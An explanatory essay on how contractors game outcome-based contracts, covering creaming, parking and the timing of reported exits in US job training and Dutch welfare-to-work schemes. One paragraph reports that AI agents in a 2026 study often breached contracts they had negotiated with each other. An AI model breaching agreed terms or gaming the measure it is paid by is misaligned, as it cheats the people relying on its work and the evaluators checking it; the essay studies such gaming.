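# Gaming in outcome-based contracts and what it predicts for performance clauses between AI agents

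## Paying for outcomes, and three ways to game the payment

Under an outcome-based contract, the contractor earns some or all of its fee only if a measured result appears. A government may pay a firm for each unemployed person who finds work, or a charity for a fall in reoffending among the prisoners it has helped. The British usually call this payment by results, and their schools worked under a version of it in the 19th century. *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, lists 52 schemes in six government departments with combined budgets of at least £15 billion. A 1982 US law tied money to results in job training programmes. *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects* (Koning and Heinrich, 2013) describes how Australia and the Netherlands later handed their employment services to private firms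 with strong performance pay.

Contractors respond to such terms, but sometimes by gaming them. Gaming means exploiting the terms or the measure to raise one's pay without producing more of what the payer wants.

### Why payers buy results

A payer who hires a firm to coach jobseekers can count the coaching sessions but cannot see how hard the coaches try. Extra effort burdens the firm and benefits the payer, so a firm on a flat fee does best by making little effort. Economists call this moral hazard. In the standard model, which Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) set out in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, the payer sees only the outcome, which depends partly on the contractor's hidden action and partly on luck. The payer therefore sets a payment for each possible outcome, and the contractor can make the well-paid outcome more likely by trying harder. The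 contractor also takes on some risk, because a recession can wipe out the income of a firm that did everything right.

Payers also buy results because contractors may know better how to produce them. An official who pays for each job found, instead of specifying every step of a job-search course, leaves the method to people who meet jobseekers every day. Supporters expect this to lead to new methods. But some contractors told the National Audit Office that experiments cost money and raise the risk of earning nothing, and that payment by results therefore suits problems with known solutions.

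### What a performance clause must fix

A performance clause makes a payment, refund or penalty depend on a measured result. The drafter has to settle six things, and a contractor can exploit any that are loosely defined.

- The cases covered. "Everyone in Leeds who has been out of work for a year" leaves little to argue about. "Suitable jobseekers" leaves someone to decide who is suitable, and that someone is often the contractor.
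- The measure. A British aid programme in Tanzania aimed to reduce malaria but paid for the number of bed nets handed out. Nets are easier to count than infections, and a net in a cupboard earns as much as a net over a bed.
- The price. A linear payment is a fixed amount for each result. A threshold payment comes only once the contractor reaches a target.
- The date. A job may count on the first morning or only after six months, and contractors will look for different jobs accordingly.
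- The judge, or evaluator, who decides whether the contractor delivered the result. This may be an official with access to tax records, or the contractor's own clerk.
- The remedy if the result fails to appear or the claim turns out to be false: no fee, a refund, a penalty, the end of the contract.

Theory gives a well-informed payer some reason to prefer threshold payments, and a less informed one a reason to prefer linear payment, which hands over a fixed share of the value. In their survey, Dütting and colleagues work through a small case with three possible actions and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the payer. If she knows every cost and probability, she does best to pay 3 for the top outcome and nothing for the middle one. This leaves her 3.5 on average, compared with at most 3 under a fixed share. The survey also presents a theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll showing that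 when the payer knows only some of the actions open to the contractor, a fixed share gives her the best worst-case guarantee. Gaming is usually an action the payer did not know about, so the theorem supports linear payment, but less strongly for public contracts, because it concerns a share of what the payer really values, and a fixed fee for each recorded job depends only on the record.

### Creaming, parking and metric manipulation

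Creaming is choosing, or favouring, the cases most likely to produce a paid result. For example, a training firm with 20 places and 100 applicants gives the places to people who left their last job a month ago. Its placement rate looks excellent, but most of the 20 would soon have found work without the training.

Parking means accepting hard cases but giving them little or no service. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) reprints an account by a subcontractor in the Work Programme, the British scheme for the long-term unemployed that began in 2011. The subcontractor said people avoided the word parking, "but it's happening", and that some firms rated clients green, amber or red. Staff saw green clients once or twice a week and expected some activity from amber clients each fortnight, while red clients might get a phone call once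 a month.

Koning and Heinrich suggest that parking may replace creaming where the payer assigns the clients and forbids refusals, because the contractor can still sort clients after they arrive. They see the same behaviour in American schools that the authorities judged by the share of pupils above a proficiency standard. Research in Chicago found that the focus on the standard left out pupils far above it as well as those far below. So a contractor may neglect any client for whom its effort is unlikely to change the result it is paid for. When payment depends on a threshold, that can include the strongest clients.

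Metric manipulation means changing what someone records, or when, without changing the underlying result. Suppose a firm earns a bonus if 60% of the clients who leave its programme in a calendar year have jobs. In late December, 100 clients are due to leave and 57 of them have work. The firm closes 95 files and keeps five jobless clients on its books until January. That raises the rate to 60% (57 out of 95), so the firm collects the bonus although no more clients have found jobs. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) tested whether strategic reporting does harm in a large government organisation, and found that it had a negative effect on the organisation's true goal.

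Gaming differs from breach in that it keeps to the letter of the contract. A firm that bills for a job that never existed is in breach. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a similar case from 1989, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils the answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. A teacher who replaces essay-writing with a term of drills on the tested skills is gaming the tests but breaks no rule. The wording of a contract can determine whether conduct is gaming or breach. If the contract requires a monthly meeting with every client, a contractor that skips the meetings is in breach, but one that holds five-minute meetings can park clients and still comply.

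Honest specialisation is harder to tell from creaming. A clinic that refers its most severe patients elsewhere and then reports better results may be dumping them, or it may be sending them where the treatment suits them better. Lu, Ma and Yuan modelled both possibilities in *Risk selection and matching in performance-based contracting* (2003). In data from Maine, they found more referrals under performance-based contracts and a better match between severity of illness and intensity of treatment, with no statistically significant increase in dumping. The difference depends on what happens to the patients the clinic turns away. If a better-suited clinic treats them, the payer gets more of what it wants, and the first clinic's improved figures are not evidence of gaming.

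Contractors rarely let researchers observe their gaming, so Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, proposed an indirect test. It compares how closely a performance measure correlates with the payer's true goal before and after payment depends on the measure. They hypothesize that a fall in the correlation indicates gaming. However, the test requires a separate measure of the true goal, and a payer who had a cheap and reliable one would probably have tied payment to it in the first place.

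### The multitask argument

Older models gave the contractor one task, so stronger incentives led to more effort but also exposed the contractor to more risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the contractor several tasks, so pay also affected how the contractor divided attention among them. This is why a measure can get worse once people are paid by it. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Advocates expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to focus on the basic skills on the test.

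In the model, a contractor that puts some effort into every task sets that effort so that

αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ for each task i,

where αᵢ is the rate of pay for measured performance on task i, tᵢ is the effort the contractor gives it, and C is the contractor's total cost of effort. In words, the contractor keeps adding effort to a task until the last unit costs as much as it earns. Now let two tasks draw on the same pool of hours, so that an hour costs the contractor the same wherever it goes. Both tasks can then get attention only if both earn the same rate. If the payer cannot measure the second task, its rate is zero, and any positive rate for the first pulls every hour towards it. A payer who needs both tasks done has to set the first rate to zero too and pay a flat fee.

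That conclusion would be absurd if people on flat fees did nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people work willingly up to some limit, and that within it they divide their hours as the payer asks, as long as their pay doesn't favor one task over another. They use this argument to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. Homeowners care a great deal about courtesy and attention to detail but cannot measure them, and a bonus for speed would lead builders to neglect both. Contracts for commercial buildings often include such bonuses, and their buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge a rival explanation, which is that homeowners keep changing their plans and would void the deadline anyway.

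The strict version of the argument, in which the right bonus is zero, assumes that hours are perfectly interchangeable between tasks. If the tasks compete less directly, the payer should weaken the bonus but not remove it. If the tasks help each other, as when a class that is good at arithmetic is easier to teach to reason, paying for the measured task increases effort on both. The payer can also split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to another on a salary. So nobody can judge a performance clause by looking only at the result it rewards.

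### When a hard client is worth helping

A contractor can have reason to neglect some clients even when the payer counts jobs perfectly. The contractor gains from helping a client only if the payment per job, multiplied by the increase in the client's chance of getting one, exceeds the cost of the help. Suppose a contractor has two clients and receives £1,000 for each one who gets a job.

| | Easy client | Hard client |
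|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job without help | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of a job with help | 60% | 10% |
| Cost of the help | £50 | £150 |
| Extra pay the contractor can expect from helping | £100 | £50 |
| Gain or loss from helping | £50 gain | £100 loss |
| Break-even price per job | £500 | £3,000 |

The break-even price is the cost of the help divided by the rise in the chance of success, which is £50 ÷ 0.10 = £500 for the easy client and £150 ÷ 0.05 = £3,000 for the hard one. Dütting and colleagues give the same ratio for the payment needed to get a team member to make an effort that the payer cannot see. Even without any ill will, a contractor paid £1,000 will help the easy client and park the hard one, and it will keep parking the hard one until the price passes £3,000.

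In this example, £3,000 is also the true cost of an extra job for a hard client, because the contractor must help 20 of them at £150 each to produce one job that would not otherwise have happened. A payer who values that job at less than £3,000 has no reason to object to the parking. Governments usually say they value it more. The Work Programme, for example, explicitly aimed to narrow the gap between easier and harder clients.

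A contractor that can choose its clients will select mostly on how likely they are to find work at all, whether or not its help is the reason. A client with a 95% chance of finding a job unaided brings in £950 on average for no service. The easy client brings in £550 after the cost of the help, and the hard client £50 if parked. On average, the payer pays the most for the first client and gains nothing in return.

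### Paying for jobs that would have happened anyway

Of 100 easy clients who receive help, 60 find work and the payer spends £60,000. Fifty of those 60 would have found work without help. British officials call such results "deadweight", and here they account for £50,000 of the payment. The ten extra jobs therefore cost the payer £6,000 each, though the contractor spent only £500 on each.

Parking makes the bargain worse for the payer. If 100 hard clients joined the group and the contractor helped everyone, the payer would get 70 jobs for £70,000, of which 15 would be extra, at about £4,700 per extra job. If the contractor parked the hard clients, the payer would get 65 jobs for £65,000, of which only ten would be extra, at £6,500 each. The contractor would lose £5,000 in fees but save £15,000 on help. Carter and Whitworth make the general point that creaming and parking mean the government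 overpays for any given job. Raising the price to £3,000 for all clients would be a very expensive fix, because the contractor would collect £180,000 for the same 60 jobs among the easy clients. The payer needs a higher price for the hard clients alone, and a way to identify them.

The proportions in the example are plausible. When the British government planned the Work Programme, it expected 28% of participants to find work without the scheme and 36% with it, according to the National Audit Office. On that forecast, nearly four in five of those who found work would have done so anyway. The 28% later proved too high, so the government had also set its contractors' minimum targets too high.

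That error shows why payers do not simply pay for results above the deadweight. Suppose the payer offers £1,000 for each job beyond the first 50 among 100 easy clients. A contractor that helps them all spends £5,000 and expects 60 jobs, which would earn it £10,000. But if only 40 clients would really have found work unaided, the same help lifts the total to 50 and earns nothing, although it has put ten more people into jobs. Chance adds to the risk, because if each client has a 60% chance of finding work, the total will often be about five above or below 60, which is half the margin on which the contractor's pay depends. The National Audit Office thought that contractors would probably not bid on such terms. The payer can replace the forecast with a measurement by using a comparison group of similar people who did not receive the service, but that group's results also vary by chance, and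 similar enough people have to be found.

Gaming is also a concern with AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision, because they can now negotiate and perform contracts with each other. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out, and the agents often breached its terms. AI models often evaluate the work too, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI*, so the payer, the contractor and the evaluator of a performance clause may all be programs.

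## US job training: choosing when to report a result

Researchers have documented metric manipulation in unusual detail in the American programme set up by the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. More than 620 local agencies trained poor and unemployed people, and part of each agency's budget depended on its results. In the late 1980s the government ran a randomised experiment at 16 of the agencies, so researchers could compare the results an agency reported with the difference its training made.

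### How the awards worked

Congress wanted the agencies to raise trainees' long-run earnings, but measuring this was expensive. The experiment at 16 agencies took seven years and cost over $21 million, by one estimate that Courty and Marschke (2003) cite in *Making Government Accountable*. So the Department of Labor, which oversaw the programme, settled for measures an agency could count. The measure with the most weight was the share of people leaving the programme in a given year who had a job on the day they left. The others were the average wage in those jobs and the cost per person placed.

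The agency had a target for each measure. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) explains that the department usually started from a level that three-quarters of agencies had beaten over the previous two years. Each state then decided which agencies earned an award and how large it was. Indiana required an agency to meet every target, while Minnesota in 1987 required five out of seven. Georgia used a pure threshold payment, with the whole award paid for reaching the target and nothing extra for exceeding it. Illinois paid more for better results until an agency was 40% above its target. In 1987 the average award was about 7% of an agency's budget, and the largest was nearly 60%.

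Staff received hardly any of this money. The rules allowed an agency to spend up to 30% of an award on pay, but when Courty and Marschke telephoned 11 agencies in 1994, every administrator denied having paid bonuses. Managers still wanted the awards because mayors boasted about them and because a bigger budget paid for more client training and raised the manager's standing. The scores were also the only precise figures anyone could use to judge an agency. So the people who did the gaming described below stood to gain little or no money themselves.

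### The 90-day window

Trainees had no common end date because they joined throughout the year, took courses of different lengths and sometimes went on to another course. Caseworkers decided when a trainee had officially left. The agency's score depended on whether the trainee had a job on that day, so caseworkers were also choosing when to measure the result. Under the previous federal programme, some agencies had kept people enrolled for two or three years after last seeing them. The department responded by requiring agencies to close the file of anyone who had received no services for 90 days.

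That left a window of 90 days, which an agency could use to improve its reported results. If a trainee had a job when her course ended, the agency would do best to close her file at once, because the job might not last. About a quarter of those with a job on their official leaving date were no longer in it three months later. If she had no job, the agency would do best to wait and close the file on the day she found one, or on day 90 if she didn't.

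Courty and Marschke (2004) found that agencies on average timed their reports to improve their results. If the agencies had reported every trainee on the last day of training, 47.0% would have counted as employed. By choosing the day, they raised the figure to 58.3%. They seem to have timed exits to improve their wage scores too. Among trainees who changed employers within the window, those who moved to a lower wage were more likely to have officially left the programme while still in the first job. Courty and Marschke explain the study step by step in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards*, edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011).

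This evidence doesn't prove gaming, because a caseworker who keeps a jobless trainee's file open may be helping her look for work, and a job she finds in the sixth week is a real job. To distinguish gaming from help, Courty and Marschke looked at the end of the year.

### The last day of June

The programme year ended on June 30, and each agency then started from zero. At that point an agency typically had some jobless trainees who had finished their courses within the past 90 days. It could close their files that day or carry them over to count in the next year. Suppose the target is 60%, 200 people have left during the year, and 20 jobless trainees are waiting.

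| | Well above target | Just above target | Below target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers with jobs so far | 140 of 200 (70%) | 126 of 200 (63%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Score if the agency closes all 20 files | 64% | 57% | 50% |
| Files the agency does best to close | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Final score | 64% | 60% | 50% |

The first agency can absorb all 20 failures and still win its award, so it clears them out and starts the new year without them. The second would lose its award if it did the same. It closes only as many files as the target allows, which in Courty and Marschke's model is

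n₁ = Nₑ/S − N,

where N is the number of people who have already left, Nₑ the number of those with jobs, and S the target. Here that gives 126/0.6 − 200 = 10. The third agency has already lost, because closing the file of someone without a job can only lower its score. It therefore "takes a bath", in Courty and Marschke's phrase, and closes all 20 files so that none of them can count against it next year.

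The data fitted this pattern. Agencies closed the files of jobless trainees sooner if the trainees finished their courses in the last three months of the program year, as one would expect if agencies cleared out their files in June. Within that late group, agencies doing either very well or very badly against their employment target closed files sooner. This result is hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation that caseworkers keep files open to help people find work, because a caseworker doing that has no reason to act differently when the agency's score is 63% instead of 70%.

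The two kinds of timing have different causes. An agency paid a fixed fee for each placement, as Dutch contractors later were, would still wait up to 90 days for a jobless trainee to find work. But it would have no reason to check its score on June 30 before deciding whose file to close, because it would have no threshold to meet.

### What the timing cost

Courty and Marschke found signs that timing the exits did real harm. If it had only changed the paperwork, and to the same extent at every agency, the department could have corrected for it by raising every employment target by 11 points. But the agencies that timed exits most aggressively produced the smallest gains in their trainees' earnings. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained in June gained less from it. Courty and Marschke conclude that managing the figures took staff time away from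 training.

Bad management could also explain the differences between agencies, because a badly run agency might train people poorly and rely more on timing to reach its targets. It explains the June results less easily, because an agency that is badly run in June is presumably badly run in March too. Still, people who train in June may differ from other trainees in ways that affect how much they gain.

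Around 1990 the department began to replace the exit-day measures with measures taken 13 weeks after trainees left. Some of these counted weeks worked or earnings over the whole period, so the choice of exit date mattered less. Agencies adapted again, and nine of 11 administrators in Courty and Marschke's telephone survey said caseworkers had started to keep track of people between exit and the 13-week check. Some agencies paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and caseworkers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. All the administrators said the agency stopped contacting trainees after that month. Some of this help may have been useful, since a person who can't get to work will soon lose the job. But Courty and Marschke suspect that the new measures may just have moved the agencies' attention from the exit day to a day three months later.

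The department also dropped the cost measure, because officials believed that it discouraged longer training. That seems to have backfired, because the measure had been steering agencies away from classroom vocational training, which was expensive and raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training. Agencies then offered more of it, according to work by Marschke summarised in Heckman and colleagues' 2011 book. Eberts (2015) notes in *Targets and Benchmarks in the U.S. Workforce System* that the laws that replaced the Act in 1998 and 2014 kept similar measures. The 1998 law moved the check to six months.

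### Good scores and lasting gains

A later check helps only if the people who do well on it are the people training helped. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in an earlier paper also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used the experiment to test this. At the 16 agencies, evaluators had randomly chosen which accepted applicants received training and barred the rest from the programme for 18 months, so the difference in the two groups' later earnings measures the programme's effect. Heckman and colleagues sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, race, schooling and work status, and checked whether the subgroups that scored better on the official measures had also gained more from the programme over 18 and 30 months.

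In many of the comparisons, groups with better scores gained less. Where they gained more, the relationship was usually weak. In one comparison, an extra dollar an hour in the wage at exit was associated with a $465 larger gain in earnings over 18 months, but the standard error was $395, and the wage explained only about 3% of the variation between groups. Measures taken 13 weeks after exit usually did worse than measures taken at exit, which weakens the case for the department's reform. The main exception was that groups of men with higher employment at 13 weeks tended to gain more in earnings.

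One reason for the poor match is that good training often leads people to seek more training or schooling, so they work less at first and earn more later. The 43 estimates are also noisy, which weakens any correlation, so I would not put much weight on the negative signs. The results are better evidence that the official measures were poor guides than that they pointed the wrong way.

Heckman and colleagues also reviewed five earlier studies of the same question, of which three were strongly negative and two were mixed. Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed the wider literature in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*. Most of the evidence they found indicated that performance management systems had not increased the average benefit of training but had led to creaming and strategic reporting.

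### A test for gaming that nobody can see

If scores are only weakly linked to lasting gains, the measure may have been poor from the start, or agencies may have spoiled it by gaming it. A general test for a fall in the correlation between scores and gains can distinguish these explanations. The final form of the test is in Courty and Marschke (2008), *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*.

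Before the 13-week check affects awards, for example, an agency scores well on it through good training or good luck. Once it does affect awards, some agencies start paying for bus fares and phoning employers. Their scores rise while their trainees' lasting gains stay the same, so the correlation between scores and lasting gains falls. A measure that was always poor would show a low correlation in both periods. The researcher doesn't need to know which tricks the agencies used, whereas the study of exit dates depended on knowing the 90-day rule in detail.

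Courty and Marschke applied the test to the introduction of the 13-week measures and found some evidence of the predicted fall in the correlation. But the department was phasing out the cost measure in the same years, which could also have changed the correlation. The test can also miss gaming. If every agency inflated its score by five points, neither the ranking of agencies nor the correlation would change. In *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Sloof and Praag (2015) later applied the test to company pay tied to measures such as economic value added, which is profit after a charge for the capital used.

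### How much creaming, and whose choice

The awards did not adjust for results that would have happened without the training (deadweight), so agencies had a reason to pick the applicants most likely to succeed anyway (creaming). The scores were also averages, so an agency with few promising applicants could raise its score by training fewer people and leaving money unspent. To discourage this, Mississippi rewarded agencies that spent at least 85% of their budgets.

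Heckman and colleagues nevertheless found that creaming did little to change the total gain from training. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without training, so they assumed that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings. They could then compare the 30th percentile of the trained group, for example, with the 30th percentile of the untrained group. Among women, the bottom fifth earned nothing with or without training. The gain was roughly constant from the 20th to the 90th percentile and rose only at the very top. An agency would have achieved about as much by picking the stronger candidates between the 20th and 90th percentiles as by picking the weaker ones. Heckman and colleagues conclude that objections to creaming must rest on fairness.

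That conclusion depends partly on the assumption about ranking. A second check compared gains by schooling, work history and receipt of welfare and found few clear differences, but Heckman and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed substantial losses in their samples. The result also concerns how much good a fixed training budget does, whereas a buyer who pays per job still pays for the deadweight.

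The extent of creaming is also hard to estimate. Heckman and colleagues cite a study of Tennessee by Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, who estimated that 61.6% of trainees would have been placed in jobs, instead of 70.7%, if eligible people had joined at random. But many eligible people had steady, low-paid jobs, and such people seldom join training programmes, so caseworkers never had the chance to turn most of them away.

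Heckman and Smith therefore followed eligible people through each stage: hearing about the programme, applying, being accepted and enrolling. Much of the apparent selection happened before a caseworker was involved. Many people with less than ten years of schooling, for example, had never heard of the programme. At the final stage, where staff had most influence, black applicants, people who had not finished high school, people from poorer families and those without recent work were still less likely to enrol, which suggests some creaming. Another study found that caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, did the reverse, favouring applicants with poor earnings prospects even though this hurt the agency's scores. This was one agency among more than 600, but it shows that staff sometimes put their own view of the job ahead of the award.

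### Targets adjusted for client mix

The department tried to make creaming less rewarding by giving agencies with harder clients lower targets. It used past results to estimate how each characteristic of an agency's clients and local economy affected its score, and then set

target = national starting level + the sum of weight × (agency's figure − national average).

Courty and Marschke calculate the 1987 employment target for a hypothetical agency, starting from the national level of 62.4%. Welfare recipients make up 35.0% of the agency's clients, against 29.8% nationally. The model multiplies this 5.2-point difference by a weight of −0.276, which lowers the target by about 1.4 points. It makes similar adjustments for sex, race, disability, local unemployment and population density. Courty and Marschke give a final target of 56.6%, but the adjustments they list add up to 3.8 points, which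 would make it 58.6%.

The weights determine how much an agency's target changes with the mix of clients it serves. If an agency raises the share of welfare recipients among its clients by ten points, its target falls by 2.8 points. If those recipients do as well as the model predicts, its score falls by the same amount, so it neither gains nor loses. An agency gains if it can find recipients with better prospects than most.

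In *Curbing cream-skimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011) tested whether caseworkers responded to these prices. When a group's price rose for reasons outside the caseworkers' control, they enrolled more people from that group. These extra trainees performed worse than the group's existing ones, as one would expect if caseworkers had been taking the strongest members first. The adjustment therefore reduced creaming between groups, but caseworkers could still cream within a group, using anything they noticed about an applicant that the formula left out.

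In 1988, nine of the 16 states in the experiment directly rewarded agencies for enrolling groups such as high school dropouts and older workers. The federal system also came to require that at least 65% of an agency's participants be "hard to serve" before it could qualify for an award, according to Barnow in *The Role of Performance Management in Workforce Investment Programs*. An agency could still meet that requirement by choosing the most employable people who fitted the label.

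## Dutch welfare-to-work: pay made wholly dependent on placements

American caseworkers could cream because they chose among applicants. The Dutch benefit agency, UWV, tried to give its contractors less choice. It sorted unemployed and disabled people into groups, such as unemployed people over 50, and hired a private firm to find work for each group. When bidding, a firm knew the group's type, expected size and payment terms, but not who would be in it.

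Koning and Heinrich studied 8,510 of these groups, with about 244,000 clients, from 2002 to 2005. During those years the agency moved many groups from contracts that paid partly for placements to contracts that paid only for placements. This let them estimate how the change affected placements, creaming and parking.

### Half the fee or the whole fee

Under the older, partial contracts, a firm typically received half the price as a fixed amount and half when the client found a job. Under the new, full contracts, it was paid only if the client found a job. An earlier version of the study, Koning and Heinrich's *Cream-Skimming, Parking and Other Intended and Unintended Effects of Performance-Based Contracting* (2010), gives the schemes' names as "No Cure Less Pay" and "No Cure No Pay".

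*Reïntegratiebeleid* (2002), a letter to parliament from the Dutch social affairs ministry (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid), set out the cabinet's aim of paying firms only for results. A result meant a regular job that lasted at least six months after the programme. The ministers foresaw creaming and proposed to counter it by tendering hard-to-place clients in small groups of similar people. An advisory council saw risks in paying only for results, but the ministers replied that these would shrink if firms knew enough about the clients before naming a price.

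Suppose the price is €4,000 and a client has a 10% chance of finding work. Under a partial contract, the firm receives €2,000 when she starts and another €200 on average. Under a full contract, it receives €400 on average. If assessing her and writing her plan costs €600, the firm profits under the partial contract by accepting her and then parking her, but under the full contract it expects to lose €200 if it does the same. The full contract also doubles the reward for each extra job, from €2,000 to €4,000, which makes it worthwhile to help some clients the firm would otherwise have parked. A firm that cares only about its average profit should therefore cream more and park less under full payment.

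The agency set the payment terms before bidding, so firms could not bargain over them. It used hardly any full contracts in 2002, but by 2005 they covered more than half of new clients. It mostly used them for groups that were easy to place. Of the roughly 50,000 clients under full contracts, about 32,000 were unemployed people with good job prospects and about 10,000 were disabled people whom caseworkers also rated as good prospects. The groups rated as having bad prospects stayed on partial contracts throughout.

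### Counting the clients who went missing

After winning a group, the firm contacted each client and drew up a plan, which the agency had to approve. The firm could send back clients it considered unsuitable. There was no formal limit, but firms knew that sending back many people would hurt their chances of future contracts. The agency recorded both the clients it assigned and those who started, so Koning and Heinrich could count those who were assigned but never started.

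Firms sent back only 1% to 3% of clients. Another 11% to 16% were not sent back but never started. Some of them had already found work, and for others the agency had not approved a plan. Some creaming may be hidden among those who never started, because a firm could discourage a client from starting without the agency formally holding it responsible.

### Separating the contract from the clients

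Firms placed 43% of clients under full contracts and 32% under partial ones. Much of this gap arose because the full contracts covered easier clients. Koning and Heinrich therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes instead of levels. If placements for one type of client rise from 40% to 46% when the agency switches the contract, and placements for types that keep the old contract rise by four points over the same years, the estimated effect of the switch is two points. They made this comparison for all 18 client types at once with a regression, which in simplified form is

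placement rate = a × F + b × X + c × year + a constant for each client type + error.

Here F is 1 for a full contract and 0 for a partial one, X stands for group features such as size, region and expected payment, and a is the effect of a full contract. They ran similar regressions for the share of clients sent back and the share who never started.

Koning and Heinrich assume that placements for the different client types would have moved in parallel without the switch. When they gave the switching types their own time trend, the estimated effect on placements fell only slightly, from 2.13 to 2.05 percentage points.

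It also assumes that each type contained similar people from year to year, which is more doubtful. New clients fell from about 105,000 in 2002 to 23,000 in 2005, and the 2002 intake may have included a backlog of people who had waited a long time. If the backlog was worse among the types that later switched, part of the apparent effect came from a change in clients. The agency also used full payment in only 13 of its 106 programmes, so the estimates rest on far fewer separate changes than the number of groups suggests.

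### More short jobs, and more selection among disabled clients

The table gives the estimated effect of moving from partial to full payment, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

| | All groups | Under 50 clients | 50 or more clients | Unemployed | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients placed in jobs | +2.1* | −0.1 | +2.7* | +2.8* | +1.2 |
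| Placed on contracts of 6 to 12 months | +2.8* | +1.5 | +3.1* | +2.3* | +3.3* |
| Placed on contracts over 12 months | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −2.1 |
| Clients the firm sent back | +0.6 | +1.2* | +0.4 | −0.1 | +1.4* |
| Other clients who never started | +2.3 | +5.1* | +1.6 | −0.1 | +5.5* |

For unemployed clients, making pay wholly dependent on placements had roughly the effect the cabinet wanted. Firms placed nearly three more people in every hundred, with no sign of extra selection. But most of the additional jobs had contracts of a year or less, and Koning and Heinrich could not tell whether these led to lasting work.

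The results for disabled clients were worse. Firms sent back more people, many more clients never started, and the rise in placements was too small to distinguish from chance. Short job contracts increased, while longer ones probably decreased. The increase in clients who never started is hard to interpret. A firm's contract gives clients no reason to find work before the programme begins, so if the contract caused the increase, it probably did so by changing how firms treated people.

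Firms nevertheless sent back few clients. For an average group, the overall estimate is about one extra client returned for every eight groups. The share returned also fell over the period, perhaps because firms realised that returning clients could lose them future work. Groups from which firms returned more clients had lower placement rates, although successful creaming should have raised them. That relationship disappeared once Koning and Heinrich allowed for differences between firms, which suggests that badly run firms sent more people back.

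### Inferring parking from the speed of placements

The agency's data did not show how much time firms spent on each client, so Koning and Heinrich looked for indirect evidence of parking. If two firms place the same share of clients, the one that parks should place them sooner. Suppose two firms have ten clients each, and four clients at each firm eventually find work. The first firm helps everyone, and its four placements take 4, 6, 8 and 14 months. The second concentrates on its easiest clients, and its placements take 3, 4, 5 and 6 months. Both firms place 40% of their clients, but the average placement takes eight months at the first and four and a half at the second.

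A firm that helps all its clients well will place more of them and place them sooner. Koning and Heinrich therefore calculated how much a higher placement rate alone would shorten the average search, and compared this with the observed change. Across all groups, searches were about 3% shorter under full contracts, while the rise in placements alone would have shortened them by about 5%, so this comparison gives no evidence of parking. Among disabled clients, searches were about 17% shorter, but the placement rate could explain a reduction of only about 3%. Koning and Heinrich concluded that firms had probably parked the hardest cases in this group.

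Firms were unusually quick to place the disabled clients who found jobs, but this statistic doesn't show that they neglected the others. When pay depends wholly on placements, a firm earns nothing until it places a client, so it has a reason to hurry even if it helps every client. Firms also placed more disabled clients on short contracts, and such jobs may be quicker to find. Either explanation could account for the faster placements without any parking.

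The test can also miss parking. A firm that stops helping hard clients and keeps the savings, without doing more for anyone else, leaves its successful clients' search times unchanged. And because the test compares full contracts with partial ones, it cannot detect parking that is equally common under both. Partial contracts give firms plenty of reason to park, since they receive half the fee whether or not the client finds work. Researchers would need records of the hours firms spent on each client to settle the question.

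### Why a small group is a risky group

Simple arithmetic predicted less parking under full payment, so any increase among disabled clients needs another explanation. Koning and Heinrich point to risk. If every client has a 40% chance of finding work, a firm with ten clients expects four placements but has about a one in six chance of getting two or fewer, which under full payment would at least halve its expected income. A firm with 100 clients has less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting 20 or fewer. Moving from a partial to a full contract removes the fixed half of the fee, which had cushioned firms against bad results.

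A firm that fears such losses will avoid spending money on clients who may never earn it any. The danger is greater with disabled clients because their training and job-matching cost more. In a large group, the good and bad luck of individual clients largely averages out, so the firm can risk spending money on a difficult one. This would explain why making pay wholly dependent on placements increased selection in groups of under 50 clients but had no clear effect on it in larger groups. It also means that the cabinet's remedy for creaming had a drawback, because small groups of similar people give a firm less room to select but expose it to more risk.

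The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests. Koning and Heinrich split the groups by size and by type of benefit, but not by both at once, so the small groups may show more selection partly because more of their clients were disabled. Firms could also spread risk across groups. Each programme had about 80 groups on average, and the market was about as concentrated as if three or four equal firms had shared them, so a firm could often offset a bad result in one group with a good one in another. Koning and Heinrich's introduction links small groups to parking as well as selection, but their parking test gave a clear result only for disabled clients. Searches were 8% shorter in small groups, but that difference could be due to chance.

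### Dates and the six-month line

Dutch firms were paid linearly, so they had less to gain from manipulating dates than the American agencies that timed exits around an annual target. Koning and Heinrich add that firms cannot choose when to report a success if the payer links client records directly to the benefits administration. The payer can then see when a client stops receiving benefits.

A firm could still keep a jobless client enrolled for longer, hoping to collect a fee if she found a job by herself. The figures show no obvious sign of this, since programmes for clients who never found work were shorter on average under full contracts (452 days) than under partial ones (514 days). But the full contracts covered easier clients, so this comparison is weak evidence of the payment terms' effect.

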